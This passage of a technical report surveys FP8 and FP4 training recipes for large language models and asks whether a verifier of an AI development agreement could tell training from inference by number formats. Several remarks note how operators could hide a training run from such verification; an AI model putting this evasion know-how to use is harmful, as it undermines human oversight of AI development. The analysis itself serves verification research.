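Small groups also explain why DeepSeek could use E4M3 throughout. The earlier recipes used E5M2 for gradients because gradients vary so much in size across a whole tensor. They vary less within a group of 128 numbers, where E4M3 usually has enough range, so DeepSeek could move one bit from the exponent to the mantissa and halve the rounding error. *To FP8 and Back Again* describes this as the first use of E4M3 in the backward pass that its authors knew of.

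The H800 caused a separate problem because its *tensor cores*, the units that do matrix multiplications, don't add up FP8 products in full FP32. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a tensor core lines up 32 products by the largest exponent among them, cuts off all but 13 fraction bits of each, and adds the result to a 22-bit register. With 13 fraction bits, neighbouring values just below 1,000 are 1/16 apart, so the sum loses anything smaller. In DeepSeek's test on two random matrices, with sums of 4,096 terms, the largest relative error was nearly 2%.

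DeepSeek's remedy resembles the chunked sums of Wang and colleagues. After every 128 products, the program moves the partial sum out of the tensor core to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, multiplies it by the scale factors, and adds it to a running total in true FP32. A sum of 4,096 terms becomes 32 sums, each too short to lose much precision. The program would have to stop at these points anyway, because the scale factors also change every 128 values. DeepSeek didn't invent this *promotion* of partial sums. Colfax Research points out that CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of multiplication routines, has supported it since version 3.2.

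FP8 also reduces traffic between chips. The experts sit on different chips, and each token's activations travel to the chosen experts and back. DeepSeek sends them out in FP8, which halves the outgoing traffic compared with BF16. The results come back in BF16 because FP8 was not accurate enough for combining them.

### What stayed in higher precision

DeepSeek kept five kinds of component in BF16 or FP32: the embedding, which turns tokens into lists of numbers; the output head, which turns the final activations into a probability for every possible next token; the gating, which picks the experts; normalisation, which keeps activations at a steady size; and attention, which relates the tokens of a text to one another. It also used more than eight bits for everything involved in updating the weights, though it reduced Adam's running averages from FP32 to BF16.

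| Part of the training step | Format in DeepSeek-V3 | Also part of inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to Fprop | FP8 | Yes |
| Inputs to Dgrad and Wgrad | FP8 | No |
| Sums inside the multiplications | 22 bits, promoted to FP32 every 128 terms | Yes |
| Activations on their way to the experts | FP8 | Yes |
| Results on their way back | BF16 | Yes |
| Embedding, output head, gating, normalisation, attention | BF16 or FP32 | Yes |
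| Gradients for the weights | FP32 | No |
| Master weights | FP32 | No |
| Adam's running averages | BF16 | No |

Training the full model a second time in BF16 would have cost too much, so DeepSeek compared the formats on smaller models. In both formats, it trained a model with 16 billion weights on 1.33 trillion tokens and another with 230 billion weights on about 0.9 trillion. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. The larger test had about a third of DeepSeek-V3's weights and 6% of its training tokens, which left some doubt about whether the result would hold for the full run. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest open models of its time, which is good evidence that FP8 did it no serious harm, but nobody knows how much better the same model would have been if trained in BF16.

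### What remains of the signature

By a rough calculation, Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad account for a little under 90% of the training arithmetic, and nearly all of that is in FP8. Each of the 37 billion weights that a token uses takes part in all three, with one multiplication and one addition each time. That makes six operations per weight, or 222 billion per token, out of a total that Zhao and colleagues put at about 250 billion. Most of the rest is attention. The FP8 share can be lower in small models, where the output head accounts for more of the arithmetic. It is 72% in *Puro-2B* (2026), in which a small laboratory trained a two-billion-weight model on consumer graphics cards.

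By comparison, the FP32 arithmetic in the weight update is tiny. At full size, DeepSeek-V3's batches had 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the program processed about 63 million tokens between one update and the next. Adam needs something like a dozen operations per weight. Even with all 671 billion weights to update, that is less than a millionth of the arithmetic in the step. (It takes a larger share of the time, because the chip has to read and write a lot of memory for each operation.)

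Nearly everything else has a counterpart in inference, because prefill for DeepSeek-V3 can use the same formats as the forward pass of training. The traffic to and from the experts can also use the same formats. Zhao and colleagues assume FP8 on the way there and BF16 on the way back when they estimate how fast DeepSeek can serve the model. The translation company DeepL, which has a cluster of 544 H100s, also uses FP8 for both training and inference. A verifier with only a count of operations by number format could have trouble distinguishing a training run from a busy prefill service for the same model.

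Training therefore no longer requires high-precision inputs to the matrix multiplications, so their absence does not rule it out. Other parts of the computation still use wider formats, but only the weight gradients and the weight update are specific to training.

### MXFP8 and other later recipes

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper (the H100's), do in hardware much of what DeepSeek had to do in software. They support MXFP8, which uses the same blocks and scales as MXFP4 but with eight-bit values, and their tensor cores apply the scales. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (Mishra, Stosic and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, describes how to train with the format.

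Like DeepSeek, they settled on E4M3 for every tensor. A model with 843 million weights trained about equally well with gradients in E4M3 or E5M2, but one with eight billion weights trained substantially worse with E5M2 gradients. This is a good reason not to rely on small tests alone.

Mishra and colleagues also changed how the program picks the scale. The published standard rounds the scale down to a power of two, which can push the largest number in a block past the top of the format. If that number is 500, the standard rule gives a scale of 1, and 500 saturates at E4M3's maximum of 448. Rounding up gives a scale of 2, so 500 becomes 250, which rounds to 256 and comes back as 512. This reduces the error from 52 to 12. They saw training problems with the standard rule that disappeared when they rounded up.

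The MXFP8 recipe leaves fewer 16-bit multiplications for a verifier to find than earlier recipes with one scale per tensor. Those earlier recipes, which NVIDIA used for its Nemotron-H models, kept some whole Transformer blocks in BF16. The newer recipe uses MXFP8 in every block and keeps higher precision only for the embedding, the output layer and the operations inside each block that don't involve weights, chiefly attention.

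The main test was to train an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than were used for DeepSeek-V3. It ran on 3,072 Hopper chips, which have no MXFP8 units, so the program rounded each input to MXFP8, then converted it back to BF16 for multiplication. Counting operations by format would have shown BF16 training, even though the inputs had only eight-bit precision.

Other developers have mostly stayed close to DeepSeek's version. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ling-1T, an open model with a trillion weights, whose developers used the same tile and block sizes. They added a normalisation step that keeps outliers from spreading from layer to layer, and a monitoring system that watches every operation for signs of trouble. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) removes many of the conversions between formats that slow FP8 training of mixture-of-experts models. The published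 comparisons with BF16 agree well:

| Work | Weights | Training tokens | Difference from BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 16 billion | 1.33 trillion | Loss within 0.25% |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 230 billion | about 0.9 trillion | Loss within 0.25% |
| *Every Activation Boosted* | 1 trillion | 0.9 trillion | Loss within 0.25%, about 0.1% on average |
| Mishra and colleagues | 8 billion | 15 trillion | Perplexity within 0.5% |
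| *FP8-Flow-MoE* | 16 billion | 0.2 trillion | Loss curves nearly indistinguishable |
| *Puro-2B* | five model sizes | 20 per weight | Loss higher by 0.0031 to 0.0039 |

(Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a difference of 0.5% in perplexity is about 0.005 in loss. For a model with a loss of 2, that is also what 0.25% of the loss comes to.)

FP8 training can still become unstable. Anand and Su (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, found repeated instabilities when training in this family of formats and looked for ways to prevent them. Instability is a real obstacle for a developer with a new model design, but less of one for an operator who copies a recipe that has already worked.

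FP8 doubles the peak speed of a chip's matrix multiplications compared with 16-bit formats. In *fp8 training from Hopper to Blackwell*, Luca Wehrstedt of Meta gives an H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and 1,979 trillion in FP8. Whole training runs gain less, because some work stays in wider formats and conversions take time. On H100s, NVIDIA measured FP8 training at 1.30 times the speed of BF16 for a model with 8 billion weights and 1.53 times for one with 405 billion. With MXFP8 on Blackwell chips, the speed-up was 1.28 to 1.37 times.

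*Puro-2B* also reports how much the slightly worse loss offsets the gain in speed. FP8 made training 1.36 times as fast, or 1.34 times after adjusting for quality, so the worse loss reduced the effective speed by only about 1.5%.

### Eight-bit formats on Chinese chips

Export controls limit China's access to NVIDIA's best chips, so a verifier may also have to deal with Huawei's formats. Luo and colleagues introduced one of these, HiFloat8 (HiF8), an eight-bit format that splits its bits between exponent and mantissa differently depending on the size of the number. Numbers between 1/8 and 16 have three mantissa bits, larger and smaller ones have two, and the most extreme have one. This lets HiF8 cover 38 powers of two, nearly as many as FP16's 40, and serve as the single format for both the forward and the backward pass.

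Luo and colleagues kept loss scaling, which a format with FP16's range needs just as FP16 does. For several of the larger language models, they also gave each tensor its own scale. Loss scaling doesn't change which formats the chip uses, so it would not help an observer who sees only the formats.

The evidence for HiF8 is thinner than for FP8. No chip could run it at the time, so Luo and colleagues simulated it on language models with up to 13 billion weights. Perplexity was mostly between 7 and 18, and ranged from 0.08 better than with FP16 to 0.13 worse. But their longest run used 21.3 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of DeepSeek's 1.33 trillion. *Max-Window Scale Estimation for Near-Lossless HiF8 W8A8 Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) reports a further 10,000 training steps, the first 500 in BF16 as a warm-up and the rest with HiF8 weights and activations. The loss differed from that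 of a BF16 run by 0.11% on average.

Huawei has since designed its Ascend 950 chips to support FP8, MXFP8 and HiF8, at 10¹⁵ operations per second in each format. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, one version is for prefill and recommendation systems and the other is for decoding and training. Both use the same silicon, so an inspector could not tell from the chip or its list of formats which kind of work it does.

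The previous generation, the Ascend 910C, which Chinese developers already have, lacks these eight-bit floating-point formats. 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型* (2026) that China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion weights, entirely on 8,192 of these chips. Its matrix multiplications were presumably in 16 bits. On such chips, 16-bit arithmetic may remain a sign of training for as long as the hardware is in use, but it doesn't rule out BF16 inference.

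### How common FP8 pretraining is

The best count of training formats comes from Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). Epoch AI searched technical reports and code for 837 notable models released since 2008 and could identify the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models about three years after their first use, and each became the default within five years. In May 2025, Epoch AI described FP8 as just emerging and thought it could be standard by about 2028.

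That forecast rests on only two earlier formats and on a sample with a large gap, because developers of many recent high-profile models no longer say how they trained them. Epoch AI also notes that models that adopt a new format early tend to be near the frontier, often in the top tenth by training computation. A count of all notable models may therefore understate FP8's share of the largest training runs, which would matter most to an agreement on AI development.

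Developers' own reports are more reliable evidence of who has used FP8. They cover Inflection-2, DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron-H, Ling-1T, DeepL's models and Meta's Llama 4 family. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 in BF16, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on *low precision training*. For Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, Meta reported pretraining in FP8 on 32,000 processors at 390 trillion operations per second each. An H100 can exceed that rate in BF16, so the run's speed would not have revealed that it used FP8. Lockwood writes in his notes on *llama 4* that Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly, so the run shows that Meta was willing to use FP8 at this scale, but not that the result was good.

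Smaller groups can now train in FP8 too. The laboratory behind *Puro-2B* used it from the first step, with no BF16 warm-up. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) extends the format beyond pretraining, using it to continue training two existing models on 160 billion tokens and then to fine-tune them.

FP8 pretraining is thus well established among developers who publish their methods, but how widely other developers use it is unknown. Epoch AI expected four-bit training to follow eventually, though stability was still a problem. Less than a year later, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) described a model that NVIDIA pretrained with a four-bit recipe from start to finish.

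## Training in four bits

Developers want FP4 because it is faster, the same reason they wanted FP8. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the peak speed of four-bit matrix multiplication is twice that of FP8 on NVIDIA's GB200 chips and three times on the GB300. FP4 numbers also take up about half as much memory as FP8 numbers. FP4 training is a harder case for a verifier than FP8 training, because many operators who serve models with four-bit weights still multiply in 16 bits. A training run with FP4 inputs could therefore use narrower arithmetic than much inference does.

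### Why four bits are harder in training

Outliers are the main difficulty in rounding a finished model to four bits. If the scale maps a block's largest value to 6, any value less than a twenty-fourth as large rounds to zero. A developer can correct for this before releasing a model, but during training the numbers change at every step, and an error in one step affects the weights used in the next.

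Rounding gradients to four bits causes a problem that inference doesn't have. Ordinary rounding turns a scaled gradient of 0.2 into 0, and if that happens at every step, a weight that should move steadily in one direction doesn't change. Stochastic rounding avoids this bias.

The backward pass uses the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so each weight is grouped into a block with different weights. If the largest value in a row block is 6, the MXFP4 scale is 1 and a weight of 0.7 rounds to 0.5. If the largest value in the same weight's column block is 0.75, the scale is 0.125 and the weight rounds to 0.75. The forward pass then uses 0.5 and the backward pass uses 0.75, so the gradients are computed with slightly different weights from those that produced the prediction. *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues, 2026)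 argues that this mismatch is a fundamental source of instability in FP4 training.

### NVIDIA's recipe

NVIDIA published its NVFP4 recipe in September 2025. It starts from the format itself, with its two levels of scaling. For a tensor $x$ and a block $b$ of 16 values, the program computes

$$g = \frac{6 \times 448}{\max_i |x_i|} \qquad\qquad s_b = \mathrm{E4M3}\!\left(g \cdot \frac{\max_{i \in b} |x_i|}{6}\right)$$

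where 6 and 448 are the largest values in E2M1 and E4M3, and E4M3( ) means rounding to that format. The chip then uses $s_b/g$ as the scale for the block. For example, if the largest value in the tensor is 13.44, then $g$ is 200. A block whose largest value is 0.70 gets 200 × 0.70/6 = 23.3, which rounds to 24, so its scale is 24/200 = 0.12. The tensor-wide factor is there to fit the block scales into the limited range of E4M3.

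MXFP4 scales can only be powers of two, which may leave part of the format unused. If the largest value in a block is just over 3 and the program rounds the scale up to avoid saturation, the scale is 1. That value then rounds to 3, and the block doesn't use the format's two largest values, 4 and 6.

For the weights, NVIDIA uses square blocks of 16 × 16 values that share a scale. A square block contains the same values when the matrix is transposed, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. The drawback is a coarser scale, since 256 weights share it instead of 16. NVIDIA expects this to be less of a problem for weights than for activations, because training can adapt the weights to the available values. Activations and gradients keep the ordinary blocks of 16.

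To deal with outliers in the multiplication for the weight gradients (Wgrad), the recipe uses a *Hadamard transform*, a kind of rotation that mixes a group of numbers by adding and subtracting them. For four numbers, the matrix is

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This turns (8, 1, 0, −1) into (4, 4, 5, 3). The outlier is now spread over all four positions, and none of the new values is small enough to round to zero. The program doesn't need to undo the rotation afterwards. It rotates both inputs, and the two rotations cancel because $H^{\top}H$ is the identity:

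$$(HX)^{\top}(HG) = X^{\top}H^{\top}H\,G = X^{\top}G$$

The transform can also create an outlier. For example, it turns (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0). NVIDIA makes this less likely by flipping some of the signs at random, and found that one random pattern of signs was enough for the whole run. The actual transforms mix 16 numbers at a time.

NVIDIA doesn't rotate the inputs to the other two multiplications, Fprop and Dgrad. Both use the weights, so the program would have to rotate the weights along the rows for one and along the columns for the other. This would bring back the mismatch that the square blocks remove. In tests on a model with 1.2 billion weights, these extra rotations increased the loss.

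NVIDIA applies stochastic rounding only to gradients. When it also tried stochastic rounding on the weights or activations of the small model, training diverged, possibly because of the extra noise.

Finally, the recipe keeps some *linear layers* (the ones that multiply by a weight matrix) in BF16. In NVIDIA's main test model, these are the ones in the first two and last eight of 62 blocks, or 16% of all linear layers. Training diverged when every linear layer was in FP4, and the last layers had the largest errors in their weight gradients. As in FP8 training, the embedding, output head, normalisation and attention also stay in wider formats, and the master weights, weight gradients and optimizer state are in FP32.

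So FP4 training brings back some of the 16-bit multiplications that developers had eliminated with MXFP8, which they can use in every block. But NVIDIA was cautious in choosing which blocks to keep in BF16. In a test that resumed training at 3.43 trillion tokens, training remained stable with only the last four blocks in BF16.

### The run on ten trillion tokens

NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, and trained the same model in FP8 for comparison. It is a hybrid of a Transformer and Mamba, a design that replaces most attention layers with ones that carry a fixed-size summary of the text so far. The two versions scored about the same on most benchmarks:

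| Benchmark | What it tests | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 62.62% | 62.58% |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 77.36% | 76.57% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 89.08% | 92.27% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 83.32% | 81.48% |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 59.93% | 57.43% |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 59.11% | 55.91% |

The two formats nearly tie on MMLU-Pro, but scores on most of the other benchmarks differ more, by up to about three points in either direction. There was only one run in each format, so differences of this size could be noise, and NVIDIA suspects that the differences in programming scores are. The benchmarks rule out a large loss of ability, but a small loss is still possible.

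Loss is a more sensitive measure. The FP4 loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for the first 80% of training, then the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% as the learning rate fell. FP8 loss typically stays within about 0.25% of BF16 loss, so moving from eight bits to four increased the loss several times as much as moving from sixteen to eight typically does.

NVIDIA trained a model with eight billion weights on a trillion tokens in BF16 and in two four-bit formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4. The loss ended about 1.5% above BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4. If closing a gap of one percentage point takes 36% more tokens, closing the remaining 1.5% gap between NVFP4 and BF16 might take 50% or 60% more. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that a gap that hardly shows up in benchmarks could still cancel much of the speed gained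 by training in four bits.

Switching to higher precision late in the run mostly closes the gap. When NVIDIA switched from NVFP4 to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, the final loss matched that of FP8 training. Switching only the forward pass to BF16 at that point reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with 6% of the run's computation in higher precision. Switching at the end, for less than 1% of training, closed part of the gap.

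Changing only the backward pass did not help, although it had helped in *FP4 All the Way* by Chmiel and colleagues (2025). That study, as Hu and colleagues describe it, simulated NVFP4 training of a model with seven billion weights on 256 Intel processors. It closed the remaining gap with a short last phase that kept the forward pass in FP4 and ran the backward multiplications in BF16. It is unclear why the two results differ.

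*Quartet* (2025), a study of MXFP4 training, separates the effects of the forward and backward passes. According to the summary of its approach in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), rounding errors in the forward pass make a model perform as if it were smaller, while bias in the backward pass makes it perform as if it had trained on less text.

### What later recipes changed

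#### Weight gradients and randomness

AMD's MI355X chips can multiply MXFP4 numbers directly. Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Large Language Models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, used them to train Llama 3.1 8B and moved the three multiplications from FP8 to MXFP4 one after another. They measured how many more tokens the model needed to reach a fixed validation score:

| Multiplications in MXFP4 | Extra tokens compared with FP8 |
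|---|---|
| Fprop | 8–9% |
| Fprop and Dgrad | 10–11% |
| Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad | 26–27% |
| All three, with a Hadamard transform without random signs | 8–9% |
| All three, with a randomised Hadamard transform | Did not converge |
| All three, with stochastic rounding | Did not converge |

Wgrad was thus the weak point, which fits NVIDIA's use of the Hadamard transform there. But the last two rows seem to contradict NVIDIA's recipe, which depends on random signs and stochastic rounding.

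The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Cim and colleagues tested each remedy alone, and NVIDIA also found that stochastic rounding alone eventually led to divergence. Cim and colleagues also appear to have used stochastic rounding in the forward pass, where NVIDIA had found it harmful. Cim and colleagues warn that FP4 recipes may not carry over to other models.

A later recipe from AMD supports this reading. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined random Hadamard transforms, stochastic rounding of gradients and square weight blocks to train a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion weights. The run converged with a final loss of 3.3418, compared with 3.3283 in BF16.

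They then halved that gap by reducing *oscillation*, in which a weight flips back and forth between two neighbouring FP4 values. This can happen when the master weight is close to the boundary between them, so that a tiny update changes how it rounds. For example, when the master weight moves from 2.499 to 2.501 at a scale of 1, the FP4 weight jumps from 2 to 3, and it may jump back at the next step. Every 200 steps, the program compares how far the master and FP4 versions of each weight have travelled. If the FP4 version has travelled more than four times as far, the program resets the master weight to the current FP4 value, which is away from the boundary. This lowered the final loss to 3.3350, or 0.2% above BF16. However, the run was very short, at about 2.1 billion tokens, and the FP4 arithmetic was simulated.

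#### Square or narrow blocks

Rahimifar and colleagues used square blocks for the gradients as well as the weights. They trained models with 1 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens, using simulated FP4 arithmetic. The final losses were about 1.1%, 0.9% and 0.8% higher than with BF16. For the smallest model, competing block-scaled methods ended with a loss about 2% higher than BF16, and FP4 without block scaling diverged after about 20 billion tokens. Using the more precise MXFP8 for the parts of attention they considered most sensitive made the results slightly worse, with a gap of 1.6% instead of 1.1% for the smallest model.

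Agrusa and colleagues replaced the square blocks with narrow ones, which lowered the loss compared with NVIDIA's recipe on a model with about 30 billion weights. Their program rounds the weights in narrow blocks for the forward pass, converts the rounded weights back to a wider format, and then rounds them again for the backward pass, in blocks that run in the other direction. The two versions aren't identical, but both start from the same rounded weights, and the narrow blocks have finer scales. So the two passes should use similar weights, but the weights don't have to match exactly for training to go well.

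The full recipe also replaces stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN, which rotates the gradients randomly and then corrects the scale of each block. Like stochastic rounding, it is right on average, but its errors are smaller. For the other tensors, the program chooses between two possible scales for each block. After a trillion tokens, the training loss was less than 1.2% above that of BF16 training for a model with eight billion weights, and less than 0.81% above it for one with 30 billion. These gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's recipe. Repeated runs differed by about 0.06% or less, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance, but most benchmark scores changed by no more than the noise.

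#### Doing without BF16 layers

Hu and colleagues asked whether a better scale format could make some of NVIDIA's safeguards unnecessary. A block scale is never negative, so they turned E4M3's unused sign bit into a fifth exponent bit. The resulting format, UE5M3, raises the maximum scale from 448 to 61,440 and can represent scales 256 times smaller than E4M3 can. Their recipe leaves out the Hadamard transform, puts all the linear layers inside the model in FP4, and measures the largest value in each tensor only once every 50 steps.

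They trained a model with eight billion weights on 188.7 billion tokens, simulating the new format in software:

| Recipe | Final training loss | Above BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.265 | – |
| UE5M3 with NVIDIA's safeguards | 2.290 | 1.1% |
| UE5M3 without them | 2.309 | 1.9% |
| NVFP4 with NVIDIA's safeguards | 2.347 | 3.6% |
| NVFP4 without the Hadamard transform or BF16 layers | 2.442 | 7.8% |

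The wider UE5M3 scale helped, and training with it stayed stable without the safeguards, whereas the NVFP4 run without them had repeated loss spikes. The safeguards still improved the UE5M3 result, but they slow training. Removing the Hadamard transform and the BF16 layers made native NVFP4 training 21% faster.

The ranking is tentative because Hu and colleagues ran each recipe only once and had to restart the NVFP4 baseline halfway through. The baseline's 3.6% gap is also more than twice what NVIDIA reported for the same model design, though NVIDIA trained on more tokens and different data.

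More seriously, the run stopped at 189 billion tokens, which may have been too early. Agrusa and colleagues trained a model of the same design with every linear layer in NVFP4, and even with their improved recipe it diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. UE5M3 might prevent this, but the run was too short to test that. They also found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that the weaker ones often looked better at first. Most of the recent proposals were tested on runs of about that length or shorter.

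#### Speed and loss

As with FP8, the measured speed-ups are much smaller than the peak figures. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained eight-billion-weight models from the Llama 3 family on up to 160 billion tokens, using native FP4 arithmetic. BF16 training processed 18,800 tokens per second on each chip. NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software reached 27,600, which is 1.47 times as fast, compared with four times in the peak figures. With custom software that merges many of the steps for finding scales and rearranging data, MXFP4 training reached 37,200 tokens per second, almost twice the speed of BF16.

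The faster MXFP4 version ended 2.11% above the BF16 loss, compared with 1.34% for NVFP4. Keeping the last four blocks in BF16 narrowed the NVFP4 gap to 0.87% and reduced speed by only 2%. Cim and colleagues found a similar trade-off between MXFP4 and FP8. Each MXFP4 step was 20% faster, but MXFP4 needed extra tokens, which reduced the overall gain to 9–10%.

The main comparisons are these:

| Work | Format | Weights | Training tokens | Result |
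|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Loss just over 1.5% above FP8 |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | MXFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Loss about 2.5% above BF16 |
| Cim and colleagues | MXFP4 | 8 billion | Up to a fixed score | 8–9% more tokens than FP8 |
| Rahimifar and colleagues | FP4, square blocks | 1, 7 and 30 billion | Up to 100 billion | Loss 1.1%, 0.9% and 0.8% above BF16 |
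| Hu and colleagues | FP4, UE5M3 scales | 8 billion | 189 billion | Loss 1.9% above BF16 |
| Hu | NVFP4, four BF16 blocks | 8 billion | Up to 160 billion | Loss 0.87% above BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 8 and 30 billion | 1 trillion | Loss under 1.2% and 0.81% above BF16 |
| Wang and colleagues | MXFP4 | 20 billion | 2.1 billion | Loss 0.2% above BF16 |

No four-bit recipe has completely closed the gap in loss at a trillion tokens or more without switching to higher precision. A 1% higher loss may be a reason for a developer competing at the frontier to stay with FP8, but it matters less to an operator who would accept a slightly worse model to hide a training run.

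### Four-bit weights without four-bit training

A model can learn to work with four-bit weights even if none of its training uses four-bit multiplication. In *quantization-aware training*, the program rounds the weights to low-bit values for the forward pass but updates a more precise copy. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value the same. The program therefore uses the *straight-through estimator*, which ignores the rounding in the backward pass and applies the gradient directly to the precise copy.

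Native FP4 training also keeps master weights and uses the same estimator, but the chip actually multiplies four-bit numbers, which makes training faster. Quantization-aware training makes the finished model cheaper to run but doesn't make training cheaper.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used quantization-aware training for its V4 model during *post-training*, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The optimizer keeps FP32 master weights. The experts hold many of the model's weights. The program rounds their master weights to MXFP4, then converts them to FP8 for the multiplications. The backward pass uses the same FP8 weights and sends the gradients straight to the FP32 copy. DeepSeek also applies MXFP4 to part of the attention mechanism.

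DeepSeek-V4 uses the FP4 weights directly when it generates answers, whether for users or for its own reinforcement learning. A single reinforcement-learning run therefore includes both inference with four-bit weights and training that multiplies by eight-bit versions of them. Training still uses higher precision than inference, but that higher precision is eight bits, which other operators use for inference.

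The label "FP4 training" also covers work that uses four bits only for storage and communication. NVIDIA's Hopper chips have no FP4 multiplication units, so in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do the main calculations in FP8 and compress activations to MXFP4 to save memory and traffic between chips. Simulated FP4 training, like NVIDIA's MXFP8 test on Hopper chips, involves no low-bit multiplications. The chips that Wang and colleagues used for it multiplied in BF16 or FP32.

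### Released models pretrained in FP4

Native FP4 training has moved beyond experiments to released models. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3 Ultra with its NVFP4 recipe. Nemotron 3 Nano, an earlier and smaller model in the family, was a BF16 model.

*Nemotron 3 Super* describes a model that has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA trained it on 25 trillion tokens and used NVFP4 for all three multiplications in most linear layers. The exceptions include the last 15% of the network and the layers that feed into attention, which used BF16. One type of Mamba layer used MXFP8 because too many of its values rounded to zero in FP4.

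By the end of pretraining, the weight gradient was also exactly zero for 7% of the model's weights. To find out why, NVIDIA trained Nano on a trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in BF16, and found about three times as many zero gradients with NVFP4. For many of the affected weights, the BF16 gradient was tiny anyway, below 10⁻¹². Switching the NVFP4 run to BF16 removed the excess zeros.

NVIDIA also tested whether Super needed a late switch to higher precision. After 19 trillion tokens, it trained a copy of the model in MXFP8 for another 1.6 trillion. The loss improved, but the benchmark scores did not, so the released model used the NVFP4 recipe to the end of pretraining.

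*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) applies the same recipe to a model with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA says this is the largest successful demonstration of NVFP4 training it knows of. At the usual six operations per active weight per token, the run took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, two thirds of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Nemotron 3 Super took about 1.8 × 10²⁴.

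Because there is no full BF16 version of Ultra to compare it with, NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. On average, the loss in NVFP4 was less than 0.4% higher than in BF16. This gap is smaller than those in the smaller experiments, but the test is also easier, because each copy had already done nearly all its training in NVFP4. The last comparison, where the gap fell to 0.03%, is not very informative because both versions were becoming unstable at the time.

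The format of a released model is a poor guide to how its developer trained it. NVIDIA offers Super and Ultra in both BF16 and NVFP4. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two successors that NVIDIA also released in both formats. One started from Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA pretrained in FP4, and the other from Nano, which it pretrained in BF16. NVIDIA made the four-bit version of the new Super by quantizing it after training, with some further training to recover accuracy. The four-bit version kept a median of 99.62% of the BF16 scores.

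NVIDIA makes the chips that make FP4 worthwhile and knows them better than other developers do, so its success with FP4 training doesn't show that every developer could do it. But the recipe and the multiplication software are public, so an operator who has the chips could use them.

Ultra's training became unstable twice. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second instability, which came after about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 didn't help, which suggests that FP4 wasn't the cause, or that the switch came too late to undo the damage. Lowering the learning rate early helped, and NVIDIA decided to end the run at 20 trillion tokens.

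The first instability, at about 8 trillion tokens, came from summing gradients at too low a precision, not from the FP4 inputs used in most of the run's multiplications. To speed up communication between chips, NVIDIA had begun summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Two small modules that predict tokens further ahead also contribute to those gradients, and their contributions were so small that they were lost to rounding in BF16. Training recovered when NVIDIA went back to an earlier copy of the model and restored the FP32 sums.

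## Master weights and optimizer states in fewer bits

The recipes for DeepSeek-V3 and NVIDIA's FP4 models use eight or four bits for most of the arithmetic in training, but they keep master weights in FP32. The update to those weights is the last part of training that clearly needs more precision than inference, and it stood out most in Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements of chip current. If developers could also do the update in few bits, or do without it, a verifier would find little difference in precision between training and inference.

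### Why small updates have to be kept somewhere

Adam divides its running average of the gradients by the square root of its running average of their squares. The size of the gradient largely cancels out, so a weight usually moves by about the learning rate or less at each step. With round-to-nearest, a low-bit weight changes only if the move is larger than half the gap to the next value the format can represent.

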